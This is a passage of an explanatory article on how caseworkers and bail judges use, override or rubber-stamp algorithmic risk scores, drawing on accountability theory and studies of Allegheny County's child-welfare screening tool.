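# Professional discretion and accountability when AI tools enter decision work

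## What discretion and accountability mean when a tool advises a professional

Public agencies, hospitals, courts and insurers use software to advise the people who decide individual cases. The software may produce a recommendation, a draft text or a risk score, which ranks a case by the predicted chance of a future event. A professional, such as a social worker, judge or doctor, usually still decides how to act on that output. Organisations tend to name this professional when asked who is responsible for the result, and some laws now require a professional to be involved. Discretion and accountability, two older ideas from law and public administration, help explain when this arrangement works.

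In an invented case, a caseworker in a city's family services office opens a report from a neighbour who saw two small children alone in a yard. Her screen shows a risk score of 9 out of 10 and a recommendation to start a formal investigation, which appears for any score above 7. The score is high mainly because the city's records hold four earlier reports about the children's mother. The caseworker knows that all four came from the mother's former partner during a custody dispute, and that investigators found nothing each time. The tool's data include the number of reports but not who made them. She can accept the recommendation with one click. To close the report with an offer of childcare instead, she must fill in a form and get her supervisor's signature, and she has thirty more reports to clear by Friday.

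The fact she knows gives her a reason that she can state and someone else can examine, but it does not settle the matter. A former partner with a grudge may be telling the truth, and the statistical link between repeated reports and later harm may be real. If she acts on her reason, her decision is an override, meaning one that departs from the tool's recommendation.

### Discretion

Discretion is the authority to choose between courses of action on one's own judgement, within limits that someone else sets. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) takes an early definition from the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1969 described discretion as a public officer's freedom to choose among possible courses of action and inaction. A caseworker who leaves a report about a family at the bottom of the pile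 until Friday is therefore exercising discretion, though no form records her choice.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. He distinguished two weak senses of discretion from a strong one. An official has weak discretion when applying the standards that bind her takes judgement, or when no higher official can reverse her decision. She has strong discretion when the authority over her has set no standard on the point. In Dworkin's example, a sergeant told to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because ranking experience takes judgement. If he is told to take any five men, he has strong discretion, though people can still criticise him for choosing carelessly or out of spite.

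The caseworker has weak discretion. The law tells her to investigate when she has reason to suspect serious harm, and she has to judge whether these facts meet that standard. Her supervisor can reverse her decision. When she overrides the tool, she is claiming that her judgement applies the legal standard to this family better than the tool's output does, and she can be right or wrong about that. Arguments about overrides often overlook this and treat professional judgement as permission to do as one likes.

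In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that choices like hers in effect make public policy. He wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", the public employees who apply policy to individual people. Their cases vary more than lawmakers foresaw, and there is never enough time or staff, so they develop routines. Lipsky held that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*). If every caseworker in the invented office learns to discount reports from former partners, the city has a policy of discounting them, although no council voted for it.

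"Discretionary mediation" describes how a professional, such as the caseworker with the score, uses discretion to interpret, adapt, follow or reject a tool's output before it affects anyone. It is not an established term. Most researchers write of discretion, human oversight or a "human in the loop". Some computer scientists write instead of an "algorithm in the loop", which treats the person's decision as primary and the software as an aid to it. The familiar phrases can leave the person's role unclear. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, complain that much research on algorithmic decisions never specifies what the human in the loop may do, including whether that person has the power to change the outcome.

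### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum could be, for example, a supervisor, court, regulator, professional board or affected person. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which "accountable" is a compliment close to "responsible" or "well run", and it lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given place.

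In the invented office, the caseworker is the actor, her supervisor is the forum, and her form is the explanation. The supervisor may ask how she knows who made the earlier reports, and then he judges whether her answer is good enough. He can refuse to sign, put a note in her file or commend her. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum rarely imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition covers rewards, as well as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress.

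The definition excludes transparency and control, which people commonly offer as accountability. If the city publishes the tool's error rates, that transparency may help a forum, but it obliges nobody to answer questions. A screen that blocked every override would control the caseworker completely without any exchange of reasons.

Public bodies answer to several forums at once, which Bovens sorts into political, legal, administrative, professional and social, each with its own standards of conduct. These forums face what he calls the problem of many hands: outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what to a decision. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account as a legal body, let the top official answer for everyone, treat every member as liable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. Bovens finds the last approach the fairest,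 but it depends on being able to see who contributed what. The caseworker's name is on the form, but the family or a court is unlikely to see anything signed by the analyst who set the cut-off at 7.

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, report one way of separating responsibility from accountability, in which responsibility is an obligation to perform a task satisfactorily and accountability is liability for ensuring that someone performs it. Managers can delegate responsibility, but in most circumstances they cannot delegate accountability that comes from law or from the organisation's own rules. On that view, the director of family services can give the caseworker the job of checking the tool's output but still has to answer for whether any checking takes place.

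### Restraint and reasons

Accountability has traditionally served to restrain discretion. Davis wanted agencies to confine, structure and check discretion, and to remove it where it served no purpose, because unchecked choice allows favouritism and inconsistency. Bovens and Zouridis give examples from the history of Dutch student grants. Officials once gave young women less than young men on the ground that women could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that he could pay for his own education. Over the twentieth century, legislatures and courts constrained such officials through principles of equal treatment and proportionality, rights of objection and cheap access to administrative judges. Inside the agencies, superiors countersigned decisions and legal staff reviewed them in advance.

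Goldsmith and Yang describe the resulting trade-off as one between discretion and standardisation. As officials tailor decisions more closely to circumstances, the decisions become less alike, and auditors find it harder to judge them all by one measure. Goldsmith and Yang still think discretion and accountability are compatible, because officials with wide discretion must still justify themselves.

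Discretion can also support accountability. A forum that wants to know why the city investigated this mother learns little from the score, which only ranks her among other families based on records. An official who cannot depart from the score can add only that she was told to follow it. A caseworker with discretion can give reasons specific to this family, and her supervisor can test them. The argument has limits, because people invent respectable reasons after the fact, and reasons don't improve accountability if nobody asks for them. Still, an agency that removes all discretion to control its staff also loses the person who could have explained the individual case.

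Replacing the caseworker's judgement with the tool's would not remove bias. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the effect of individual human decisions, from "wholesale bias", where one automated mechanism treats a whole population in the same skewed way. A prejudiced caseworker harms the families on her own list, while a flaw in how the tool counts reports affects every family in the city, though it might be easier to find because it is uniform.

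Goldsmith and Yang take up the idea of "accountable discretion", which they trace to a 2014 work by Goldsmith and Crawford. The idea is that officials supported by good data could use more judgement without any loss of democratic control. Goldsmith and Yang suggest that AI tools may make such judgement better informed and easier to trace, but their paper is conceptual and illustrates the idea without testing it. However, one study they cite, Jorna and Wagenaar's examination of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands in 2007, found that a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them.

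That omission matters most when the professional agrees with the tool. A log entry reading "accepted" is the same whether the caseworker weighed the custody dispute for an hour or never opened the file. Accepting the output without opening the file would be rubber-stamping, the formal approval of a tool's output without real examination. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. Adensamer and colleagues cite a related laboratory experiment from 2008, in which participants worked with a fault-diagnosis aid that had performed well and then gave wrong advice. All of them were complacent to some degree and checked too little of the available information. Time pressure is another cause. A caseworker who distrusts the score entirely may still click "accept" on thirty reports because she has only one afternoon to review them.

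### From the front line to the designers

Software can also move discretion to other people. Bovens and Zouridis follow the Dutch student grants through three stages. At first, officials decided each application and often knew the students. In the mid-1960s the agency brought in computers to store data and print letters. Automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. Printed letters need fixed categories of decision, and those categories determine what information officials have to collect, so the collection can follow a template too. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. In the last stage, which Bovens and Zouridis call the system-level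 bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and staff handle individual cases only when someone complains or objects.

Automation removed both the official who looked out of the window for cars and the official who could make an exception. Discretion moved to system designers and legal policy staff, who had to define vague words in the statute and turn them into decision trees. Their choices bound every applicant. In one case, an administrative court rejected how they had translated the rules on travel expenses into the student-finance software. Bovens and Zouridis ask who routinely checks these designers, since the older safeguards developed around the official at the counter.

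Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), adding data analysts to the people who hold this kind of power. They report that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of some 11 million yearly tax returns, and that even IT experts could hardly separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve what the engineers propose. The thesis concerns large agencies that process routine cases under detailed rules, and they make no claim about police, social work, schools or courts. The invented caseworker is therefore strictly outside its scope, but her position resembles that of the grants official around 1980. Somebody decided that four reports count as four, no matter who made them, and so exercised discretion over her case without seeing it.

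Tschiatschek and colleagues offer terms for the two positions. A strategic decision-maker introduces the tool and chooses what it should achieve; a practical decision-maker uses it on individual cases and makes the final choice. Their model has the strategic decision-maker pick the algorithm *A* with the highest value of

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₗ*ρ*ₗ(*A*),

where *g* is the main objective, each *ρ* is a social statistic such as the change in women's unemployment, and each weight *w* expresses how much that statistic matters. If practical decision-makers can override without limit, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the value of *F* that results, since the staff may follow any policy they like. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that a cap on overrides does not fully solve this. Even when staff may change only a small fraction of recommendations, there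 are situations in which a strategic decision-maker who ignores their behaviour picks the wrong algorithm. The proof shows that such situations exist and leaves open how common they are. One remedy they consider is to choose the algorithm that does best under the worst policy the staff could adopt.

In the model, the practical decision-maker can introduce errors as well as correct them. She brings in information that the algorithm lacks, sometimes on purpose and sometimes through unconscious bias, so a caseworker who can take the custody dispute into account could also let a dislike of single mothers affect her decision. She can also make mistakes because nobody has told her what the tool is for. If the director bought it partly to reduce needless investigations of poor families, the caseworker can serve that aim only if she knows about it.

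Adensamer and colleagues observe that staff usually keep final responsibility for decisions but have no say in whether or how their employer adopts the tool, while managers expect them to work faster and to check suggestions they only partly understand. This is role misalignment, a mismatch between the responsibility someone bears and the authority, information, time or incentives they have to carry it.

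### Who takes the blame

Role misalignment becomes visible when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

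One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer function, and the pilots had to take over. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and it sounded again each time a pilot made the right correction. Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor on other aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' loss of control. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so she does not clear them of blame. She objects that blame settled on the nearest operators while the people who had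 designed, certified and maintained the system stayed in the background.

Elish also describes a contrasting case from the 1980s, in which a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Moral crumple zones therefore seem most likely after a sudden, public accident in which the operator appeared able to act. She studies only perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

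Her examples come from control rooms, cockpits and cars, so they apply to office decisions only by analogy. The caseworker has hours to decide, while the pilots had four minutes, and if she overrides the score out of carelessness she deserves blame for it. But even a caseworker who trusts her own judgement has reason to go along with the tool. If she closes the report and a child is hurt, the record will show that she signed off despite a score of 9. If she accepts the recommendation and investigators spend weeks on a family that only needed a babysitter, probably nobody will ask her to explain.

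Blaming her could also leave an accountability gap, in which no forum can make anyone with real control over the decision answer for the harm. The public would see that someone had been blamed and lose interest, and the director and the analyst would keep their cut-off at 7.

### Five questions for every case

The concepts above suggest five questions to ask about any decision in which a tool advises a professional. The questions are a working test for comparing cases. Nobody has validated them as a measure, and good answers to all five would not prove that a decision was correct.

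1. Does the professional know something relevant that is missing from the tool's data? The caseworker does. Where a professional sees only what the software already contains, an override has less to recommend it, and may add little beyond inconsistency.

2. May the professional depart from the tool's output? This asks about formal authority. The caseworker has it, subject to a signature.

3. Can the professional afford to? Authority on paper is worth little to someone without the time or training to use it, or whose career would suffer for one unlucky override. With thirty reports waiting and her name on the form, the caseworker might well decide that she cannot.

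4. Does anyone record the professional's reasons? Her office does so for overrides only. Her supervisor will therefore never learn why she agreed with the tool, or whether she had any reason at all.

5. Does a forum question whoever had control? The supervisor questions the caseworker about her part. Somebody would also have to question the director who bought the tool and the analyst who set the cut-off, and in the invented city nobody does.

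## Child protection: caseworkers who see a risk score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is much like the tool in the invented office. When a teacher, neighbour or relative reports that a child may be suffering neglect, county staff either "screen in" the report and send an investigator to the family, or "screen out" and take no further action. The tool gives them a risk score to consider when they decide. An unneeded investigation can traumatise a family and may be a first step towards foster care, while wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the tool as the best-known and longest-lasting predictive tool in American child welfare.

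### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires staff to send every report that meets its definition of abuse to an investigator, so the score affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up 85 per cent of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Staff screened in 44 per cent of them between 2010 and 2019.

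A caseworker takes the call, questions the caller and looks up the household in county records. She judges how much danger the child is in and recommends whether to investigate. In the process that Cheng and colleagues observed, she runs the tool only after making this recommendation. The order matters because it gives her a view of her own to compare with the score. A supervisor then reads her report and the score and makes the final decision. The investigator who later visits the family works in a different office and never sees the score.

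The first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. The designers fitted both models to reports from April 2010 to July 2014, using records of past child welfare contact, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health for the people named in each report. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, where each point covers about a twentieth of the cases, and showed staff the highest score that any child in the report had on either model. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15.

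The score ranks children by how likely it is that someone will report them again or that a court will order their removal from home. It does not directly measure harm to the child. The designers saw problems with predicting new reports and dropped that model in 2018, so later versions predict only foster care placement. They also stopped using public-assistance records and added birth records. The version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe does not use race as a predictor.

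The highest scores trigger a default decision. In the tool's first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more led to a "mandatory" screen-in, and 29.3 per cent of children in the discretionary reports had such a score. Only supervisors, not caseworkers, could override it, and they had to document their reasons for later review. Supervisors screened out 21.0 per cent of the flagged children.

Later versions replace the number with a "High Risk Protocol" notice when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A supervisor must still approve any decision to screen out. A "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends closing a report when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. The caseworker can still send that family to an investigator without anyone's approval, so it is easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to leave one alone.

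The tool still appears to be in use. In an article published in July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues describe its operation in the present tense and call the third version, which dates from July 2019, the most recent. But their data end in September 2019, and the decisions that Cheng and colleagues analysed end in May 2018, so the measured effects all come from the tool's first few years.

### Workers compared with the tool alone

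Some critics feared that the county might one day save money by letting the score decide. Cheng and colleagues calculated what that would have done to the gap between the rates at which the county investigates Black and white children. They imagined a policy that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that the tool labels high risk. They then compared it with what workers decided when they had the score in front of them, and with what workers had decided before the tool existed. As first published, the results were these:

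| Who decides | Period | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without the tool | January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The same team later published corrected figures in an extended analysis. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a separate study of the county by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, supports the direction of the result. It found much smaller disparities in the workers' decisions than the algorithm would have produced by itself. In most research on judges, by contrast, departures from risk scores have tended to widen racial gaps.

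The rates in the table are less reliable than the gaps between the races. They suggest that staff investigated far more families of both races after the tool was introduced, but in Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, which uses data going back to 2010, the rate for white families hardly changed.

The size of the tool's gap also depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because it would have sent about as many children to investigation as the workers did. That cut-off produces the second-largest gap of any between 10 and 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off in that range.

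Workers departed from the imagined policy in both directions, for more than a third of the children of each race. They screened out 22.3 per cent of all Black children and 17.6 per cent of all white children despite high scores. They investigated another 13.1 per cent of Black children and about 19.5 per cent of white children despite lower scores. (The paper prints the last figure as 29.5 per cent, which does not fit its totals.) Some of these departures were not overrides in the usual sense, because staff treated scores from 10 to 14 as no recommendation.

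A smaller gap may not be fairer, because if children in one group face more danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also measured accuracy. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for the workers. They counted a decision to screen in as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as right if neither happened.

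That test favours the tool, because its designers built it to predict very similar events. The events also depend partly on the decision being tested. If nobody investigates a family, the child is less likely to enter foster care, whatever is happening at home.

### What the workers were looking for

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in the screening office. The staff asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was using drugs. They were not trying to predict foster care. One caseworker said that the risk of removal within two years did not feel very relevant to her decision.

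A supervisor explained that a second report does not necessarily mean staff were wrong to close the first. The first might be about a mother who smoked on the porch beside her newborn, and the second might allege that she had beaten her ten-year-old. Cheng and colleagues say that comparing the workers' accuracy with the tool's may amount to scoring the workers on "a game that they are not playing".

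The disagreement over outcomes affects how to interpret an override. Staff must by law decide whether a child needs protection, while the score is a narrower prediction about later events. A worker who departs from the score may be wrong about the child, but a later foster-care record is not enough on its own to establish that.

Staff also had facts that the tool lacked. In one case, a judge had told the county to look into a family after a teenager's probation hearing. The family's long history with public services produced a score of 20. The teenager was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation and wanted to screen the report out. In another case, a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and none of the reports had been substantiated. The caseworker attributed the reports to retaliation.

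Such knowledge could also count against a family. When a caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, the tool recommended closing the report. The caseworker said she would override the recommendation because the allegation was serious and an earlier report contained a similar one.

These interviews offer only indirect evidence of the reasons for the 2016 to 2018 figures, because they took place three years later, when the office was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the statistics on race before asking how they tried to make fair decisions, which may have encouraged flattering answers. The answers still differed. Five caseworkers said they considered a family's race to allow for biased reporting, while two others and three supervisors said they did not look at race at all. One supervisor said the smaller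 gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

### A glitch in the scores

A technical fault provides better evidence that staff used their own judgement. For roughly the first year and a half, some database queries returned zero for families who did have records, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some reports. This accident gave researchers a natural experiment, a comparison they could not ethically have arranged.

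Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so staff were paying attention to it. But they followed a score less often when it was wrong. In particular, they avoided errors of omission, in which a falsely low score leads someone to overlook a child in danger.

This probably happened because staff could see what the faulty queries had missed. They had heard the call and could open the county records the tool drew on. A caseworker who has just read about a father's arrest has reason to doubt a score calculated as if the family had no history. But the errors were often mild, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would handle a badly wrong score.

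Fogliato and colleagues found one exception, a slight tendency towards automation bias in reports that needed a supervisor's approval to screen out. Staff had the same records and training for these reports, but the county had made it harder to disagree with the score by adding an extra step and showing a word like "mandatory" on the screen.

### Whether the tool itself narrowed the gap

The county never proposed making decisions from the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with an unsupervised tool purely theoretical, and they ask what changed when workers who had used only their own judgement began to see a score. An agency deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs to know this.

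The study covered 79,725 neglect reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. It compared how often staff screened in reports involving Black children and reports involving only white children, before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016, and attributed the change in the gap to the tool. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or almost a third. The result held after adjusting for the type of allegation, the type of caller and the children's ages.

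Most of the change came at the top of the scale. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65 per cent. The default for most of these reports was to screen them in, so the gap narrowed most where the county restricted discretion most. The tool also made investigations more common in this group as a whole. Before 2016, staff seem to have closed high-scoring reports about white families more often, and the default made that harder.

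Two other results fit this explanation. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as missed if staff closed it and a child entered foster care within six months. The rate of missed reports fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Racial gaps also varied less among the 29 screeners they studied after the tool was introduced. Several of these screeners had shown very large gaps before then.

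This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, since the two studies start from different baselines. Workers could start with a gap of about 11 points and end with one of 9 after adopting a tool that would have produced a gap of 20 on its own. The tool's default may have prevented some uneven leniency at the top of the scale, while workers' judgement may have kept the tool's larger disparities out of their other decisions. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, the county benefited from limiting discretion for some reports and preserving it for others.

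It is less certain that the tool caused the improvement. Fogliato and colleagues also compared decisions before and after its introduction and found no significant change in disparities. Cheng and colleagues saw the gap narrow but did not attribute this to the tool, because the county had changed other practices around the same time and had not introduced the score at random. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer data series, which may have let them detect a change that a shorter one would miss. Even in their data, the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then grew again, and only the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

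They found a similar pattern in foster care. The racial gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48 per cent. This estimate uses abuse reports as a control group, because staff must investigate all of them regardless of score. It only just reaches the weakest conventional level of statistical significance.

Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped design the tool. Their involvement makes outside confirmation more valuable, though it does not make their findings wrong, and they describe their methods in enough detail for others to dispute them. The closest thing to an outside test, the before-and-after comparison by Fogliato and colleagues, did not find the effect. That team also had a link to the tool, because its member Alexandra Chouldechova was lead author on a 2018 paper about the tool's development,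 validation and fairness audit.

### Listening to the discussion in Douglas County

The Allegheny studies mostly infer what staff were thinking from what they decided. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed what staff said to each other, using transcripts of 41 filmed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county's tool also gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance of foster care within two years. As part of a randomised trial, only some of the teams could see the score, and they were told to look at it after they had discussed the report and reached a view.

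The researchers found two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to some cuts on the child that might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule them out as injuries. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was not comfortable with the decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Only some of the 207 reports came with a visible score, so a rate of two in 207 would understate how often seeing a score changed a decision.

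Eiermann and colleagues also regressed the decisions on the scores and found no significant link (a coefficient of −0.02, with a *p*-value of 0.72). The sample was small enough that the analysis could have missed a modest influence. A larger trial in the same county, which they cite, found that staff who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The lack of a link is also odd because, if the staff had been assessing the same thing the tool predicts, their decisions should have matched the scores to some extent even if nobody had looked at them. Again, the staff seem to have been assessing something different.

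When a score agreed with the team's decision, the caseworkers said that it "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. When a score conflicted with the decision, the caseworkers looked for what the tool had got wrong, saying that it gave too much weight to old records or to alcohol, or that it could not account for a recent divorce. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called useless.

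Many of these objections were sensible. One team kept a report closed despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind it. But caseworkers usually defended their decision when the score disagreed with it, and they grew more confident when it agreed, even though they had learned nothing new about the child. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, but it can leave errors in place just as easily, because a team that examines a score only when it is unwelcome will rarely discover its own mistakes.

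The caseworkers knew about the cameras, so they may have been more thorough than usual. The meetings also took place in the tool's first months, after a single three-hour training session. Some staff admitted they had not read the training materials.

### Small effects and one encouraging trial

A larger study from another western county suggests that a score can have some influence and then lose it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a limitation in the county's case management system that let teams see the score if they met in the morning but not in the afternoon. The dataset has about 130,000 observations, each linking one child to one report, from October 2020 to September 2023.

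Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk families. When they screened in a low-risk report, they were more likely to choose the county's informal assessment over a formal investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan found no comparable increase in investigations of high-risk families. The effects were small and faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. Staff may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept opening it out of habit and stopped caring what it was.

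The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use 6,845 observations. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The two sets of teams also differed. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, so the simple averages count against the claim that access to the score reduced investigations. Vaithianathan works at the research centre in Auckland that helped Douglas County develop its tool.

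Inexperienced staff may rely on a risk score more than their colleagues do, because they have seen fewer families to compare a new one with. Haim and Vaithianathan think this is possible but could not test it. They add that experienced staff are not necessarily better at predicting risk. If inexperienced staff do rely on the score more, that could be a weakness or a reasonable response to knowing less, depending on how good their own judgement would have been.

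Grimon and Mills found a more encouraging result in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that randomised child protection workers' access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, access reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities in contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children, although only 4 per cent of the children involved were Black. Hospital injuries are a better test than foster care because they are closer to the harm the agency exists to prevent, and its staff do not decide when they occur.

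Grimon and Mills thought the pattern of results suggested that the score had freed workers to concentrate on other parts of the allegation. If so, workers benefited from the score without necessarily following it. Counting how often staff agree with a tool or override it would miss this kind of benefit.

### Reasons spoken and reasons recorded

Staff in these offices had real discretion. They knew things that the tool did not, and they had and used the authority to disagree with it. They could also explain themselves, at least to colleagues. Allegheny staff discussed difficult reports across their cubicles, and supervisors sent reports back when they noticed gaps or mistakes. One caseworker said her supervisor knew straight away when she had got something wrong, while another said she had very little power of her own.

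The written record was much less informative. Cheng and colleagues describe an Allegheny rule that requires documented reasons when a supervisor overrides a mandatory flag. The county gave them data that included the scores and final decisions, but they had to visit the office to ask staff why they had departed from the tool, years after most of the decisions. As in the invented office, nothing in the data explained why staff agreed with a score in an ordinary case.

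Staff in Douglas County gave reasons for almost everything, and the researchers could study those reasons because they had arranged for the county to film the meetings. Their agreement with the county forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends, so a parent who wanted to know why an investigator had come to the door could not use the transcripts.

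Written reasons matter partly because some of the spoken ones rested on mistakes about the tool. Douglas County caseworkers expected high scores for parents with criminal records, but their tool did not use parents' criminal justice data. Several people in Allegheny believed that receiving welfare raised a family's score. County documents state that for 45 per cent of families, receiving benefits went with a lower score than similar families had without them. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the staff could still have been partly right, because poor families also appear more often in other records that raise the score. The belief affected decisions about families, and an analyst could have checked it if staff had written it down as a reason for departing from the tool.

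Allegheny County did more than the invented city to let outsiders examine the people who controlled the tool. It commissioned an impact evaluation, published an ethical analysis and technical documentation, and gave its data to researchers who were free to criticise it. It also disclosed the glitch, which Fogliato and colleagues praise as unusual. This openness made most of the evidence in this case possible. By Bovens's definition it is still mainly transparency, because researchers cannot make the county answer them. If staff investigated a family after a wrong score, disclosing the glitch did not by itself give that family anyone to question.

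Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff should presume high-scoring reports need investigation, and that a team that disagrees should have to give its reasons. This rule is close to the Allegheny default. It would produce a record, and the results from Allegheny's highest scores suggest that it might also reduce some uneven treatment. But Fogliato and colleagues found slight automation bias under just such a rule, and staff would still not have to explain agreeing with the presumption. Requiring a short reason for every decision would treat the two choices equally, but it would take time, and screeners in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had, on average, at most 15 minutes to discuss each report.

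## Bail judges: what overrides of a risk score are worth

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) uses his case in *Who decides?* to introduce a choice American judges make every day. After an arrest, a judge can let the defendant go home until the trial, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, or demand money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are there.

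The bail decision depends on a prediction, and many courts give judges a risk score to help with it. This makes a judge's overrides easier to grade than those of the Allegheny caseworkers, whose legal question was broader than the one their tool answered. In the city with the most detailed evidence on bail, the law lets judges consider only what the tool predicts, which is whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct.

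### The score and the recommendation

Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve questions. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), one missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate band. If court staff could not verify that he had enough to live on, he got one more point and became high risk.

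Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates a prediction like this from the recommendation that may come with it. The prediction ranks defendants by risk, and the recommendation is advice to the judge on how to act at a given level of risk. That advice depends on how much risk the people who wrote it will accept, so the same 13 points could come with a recommendation to release the defendant or to require money bail.

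Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and again on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of the total, and releasing everyone else, sometimes with check-ins.

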